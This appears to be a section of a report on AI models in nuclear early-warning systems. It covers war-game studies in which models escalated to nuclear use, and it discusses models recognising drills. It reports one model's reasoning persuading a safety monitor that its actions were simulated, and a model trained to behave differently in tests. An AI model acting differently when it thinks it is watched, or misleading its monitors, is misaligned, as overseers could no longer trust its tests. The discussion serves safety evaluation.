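Two studies in 2026 put language models into imaginary nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had chosen the action knew about the change.

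| Model | Times it played a side | Used battlefield nuclear weapons | Reached threats of strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from the accident rule, which raised its already extreme choices to the maximum, whereas Gemini chose its all-out war deliberately. No model picked any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing.

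The result most relevant to early warning is that GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the plot. Even so, engineers who tested a model without a time limit would have good reason to test it again with one, since a warning chain may have only minutes to act.

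*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used simpler questions on a much larger scale. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate in a crisis, and the researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times by choosing from a fixed list. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in 2 per cent or more of its answers.

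The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and in about a quarter of cases they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. On average, the models recommended nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

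GPT-5.2 took part in both studies and looks far more dangerous in Payne's. Part of the difference comes from counting whole games, each of which gives a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using one each turn, and the turns were independent, it would do so in 28 per cent of games lasting 16 turns, about the average in Payne's study. GPT-5.2 did so in 64 per cent of its games. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the set-up, since Payne's models were trying to beat an opponent and Jensen's were recommending a policy.

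#### What carries over to a real crisis?

Neither study tested whether a model can judge if an alert is real, as a warning officer must. The models could probably also tell that the crises were invented, since one study looked like a strategy game and the other like an exam. A model that treats nuclear war as a move in a game may be more restrained when it thinks that people would die. But a model may also have shown more restraint because it thought it was being tested, and show less in a real crisis. The experiments on awareness support both possibilities, so the rates of nuclear use are poor predictions and could be too high or too low.

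Comparisons within a study are more reliable. If GPT-5.2 thought all of Payne's games were fake, this can't explain why it became so much more aggressive under a deadline, unless the deadline games looked more artificial. The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found is also hard to attribute to suspicion, because the five prompts differed only in the order of the answers. A model might be steadier in a real crisis, but nobody has evidence of that.

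People who play war games also know that they are playing. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their figures do not show that the models were more aggressive or less consistent than officials would have been. But governments have a record of how officials acted in real crises, and they have none for these models.

### Ways round the dilemma

#### Hiding the label

Engineers could withhold the drill label from the model and have a simple external program route its output, as proposed earlier for warning systems in general. The model would then process drill and live data the same way, and mistaking one for the other would not affect where its reports went. The incidents of 2026 support this design because the models kept relying on a false label.

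An AI may recognize a drill from the data itself, even when the label is hidden. Li and colleagues' transcripts also had no label, and the models still sorted most of them correctly. Hiding the label therefore does more to protect the live system than to make the drill a reliable test of how the AI would behave in a real attack.

The outside program must also ignore the model's account of events. One of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions during its incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning convinced it that everything was simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of them.

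#### Replaying real feeds

Recordings of real sensor data contain none of a simulator's quirks. They suit a model that only reads data, and engineers could also use them for the paired runs described in the previous section. Recordings of real launches and past false alarms would make harder tests than an invented script.

No recording of a mass attack exists, so engineers would have to add simulated missiles to a real background, and the model might detect the addition. Research on conversations gives some reason to worry about this. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed making realistic tests by having the model under test rewrite the last reply in a real conversation. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages, but the remaining text still carried traces of the model that had written it.

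A recording also can't respond to a model's actions, such as a request for a second radar scan. Anthropic had a similar reservation about its own reruns, which started newer models partway through another model's actions and usually let them take only one turn.

#### Measuring or suppressing recognition

Engineers could use a probe to estimate how strongly a model suspects a drill, and give less weight to results from drills the model recognised. They could also suppress the suspicion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal signals until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Anthropic has tried suppressing such signals in a released model, Claude Mythos Preview.

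Hua and colleagues could tell that the method had worked because they had built the difference into the model and knew how it behaved outside tests. Nobody knows what the right answer looks like in a mass attack, so if an altered model performs well in a drill, it might be showing how it would behave in an attack, or only how it behaves after the alteration. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which a defence ministry that rents a commercial model may not have.

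Measurement is still useful because it can expose a bad drill. If the probe shows that a model suspected a drill from the first minute, engineers know not to rely on the result and can look for what revealed the drill.

#### Narrowing the task

A model that only compares two displays, or classifies one radar track at a time, is not put in situations where it could blackmail an executive or try to win a war. It has fewer ways to act on a suspicion, and engineers can check its answers against known cases. Using such a narrow model avoids more of the dilemma than the other approaches do, but it gives up what general models do best, such as connecting a diplomatic letter to a radar track.

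A narrow model with no awareness of being tested can still respond differently to drills and attacks if it has learned one simulator's quirks, as the COVID-19 models learned the markings on X-rays. Engineers can look for this by testing the model on simulators built by different teams. They can limit the harm by having the model mark doubtful tracks instead of hiding them.
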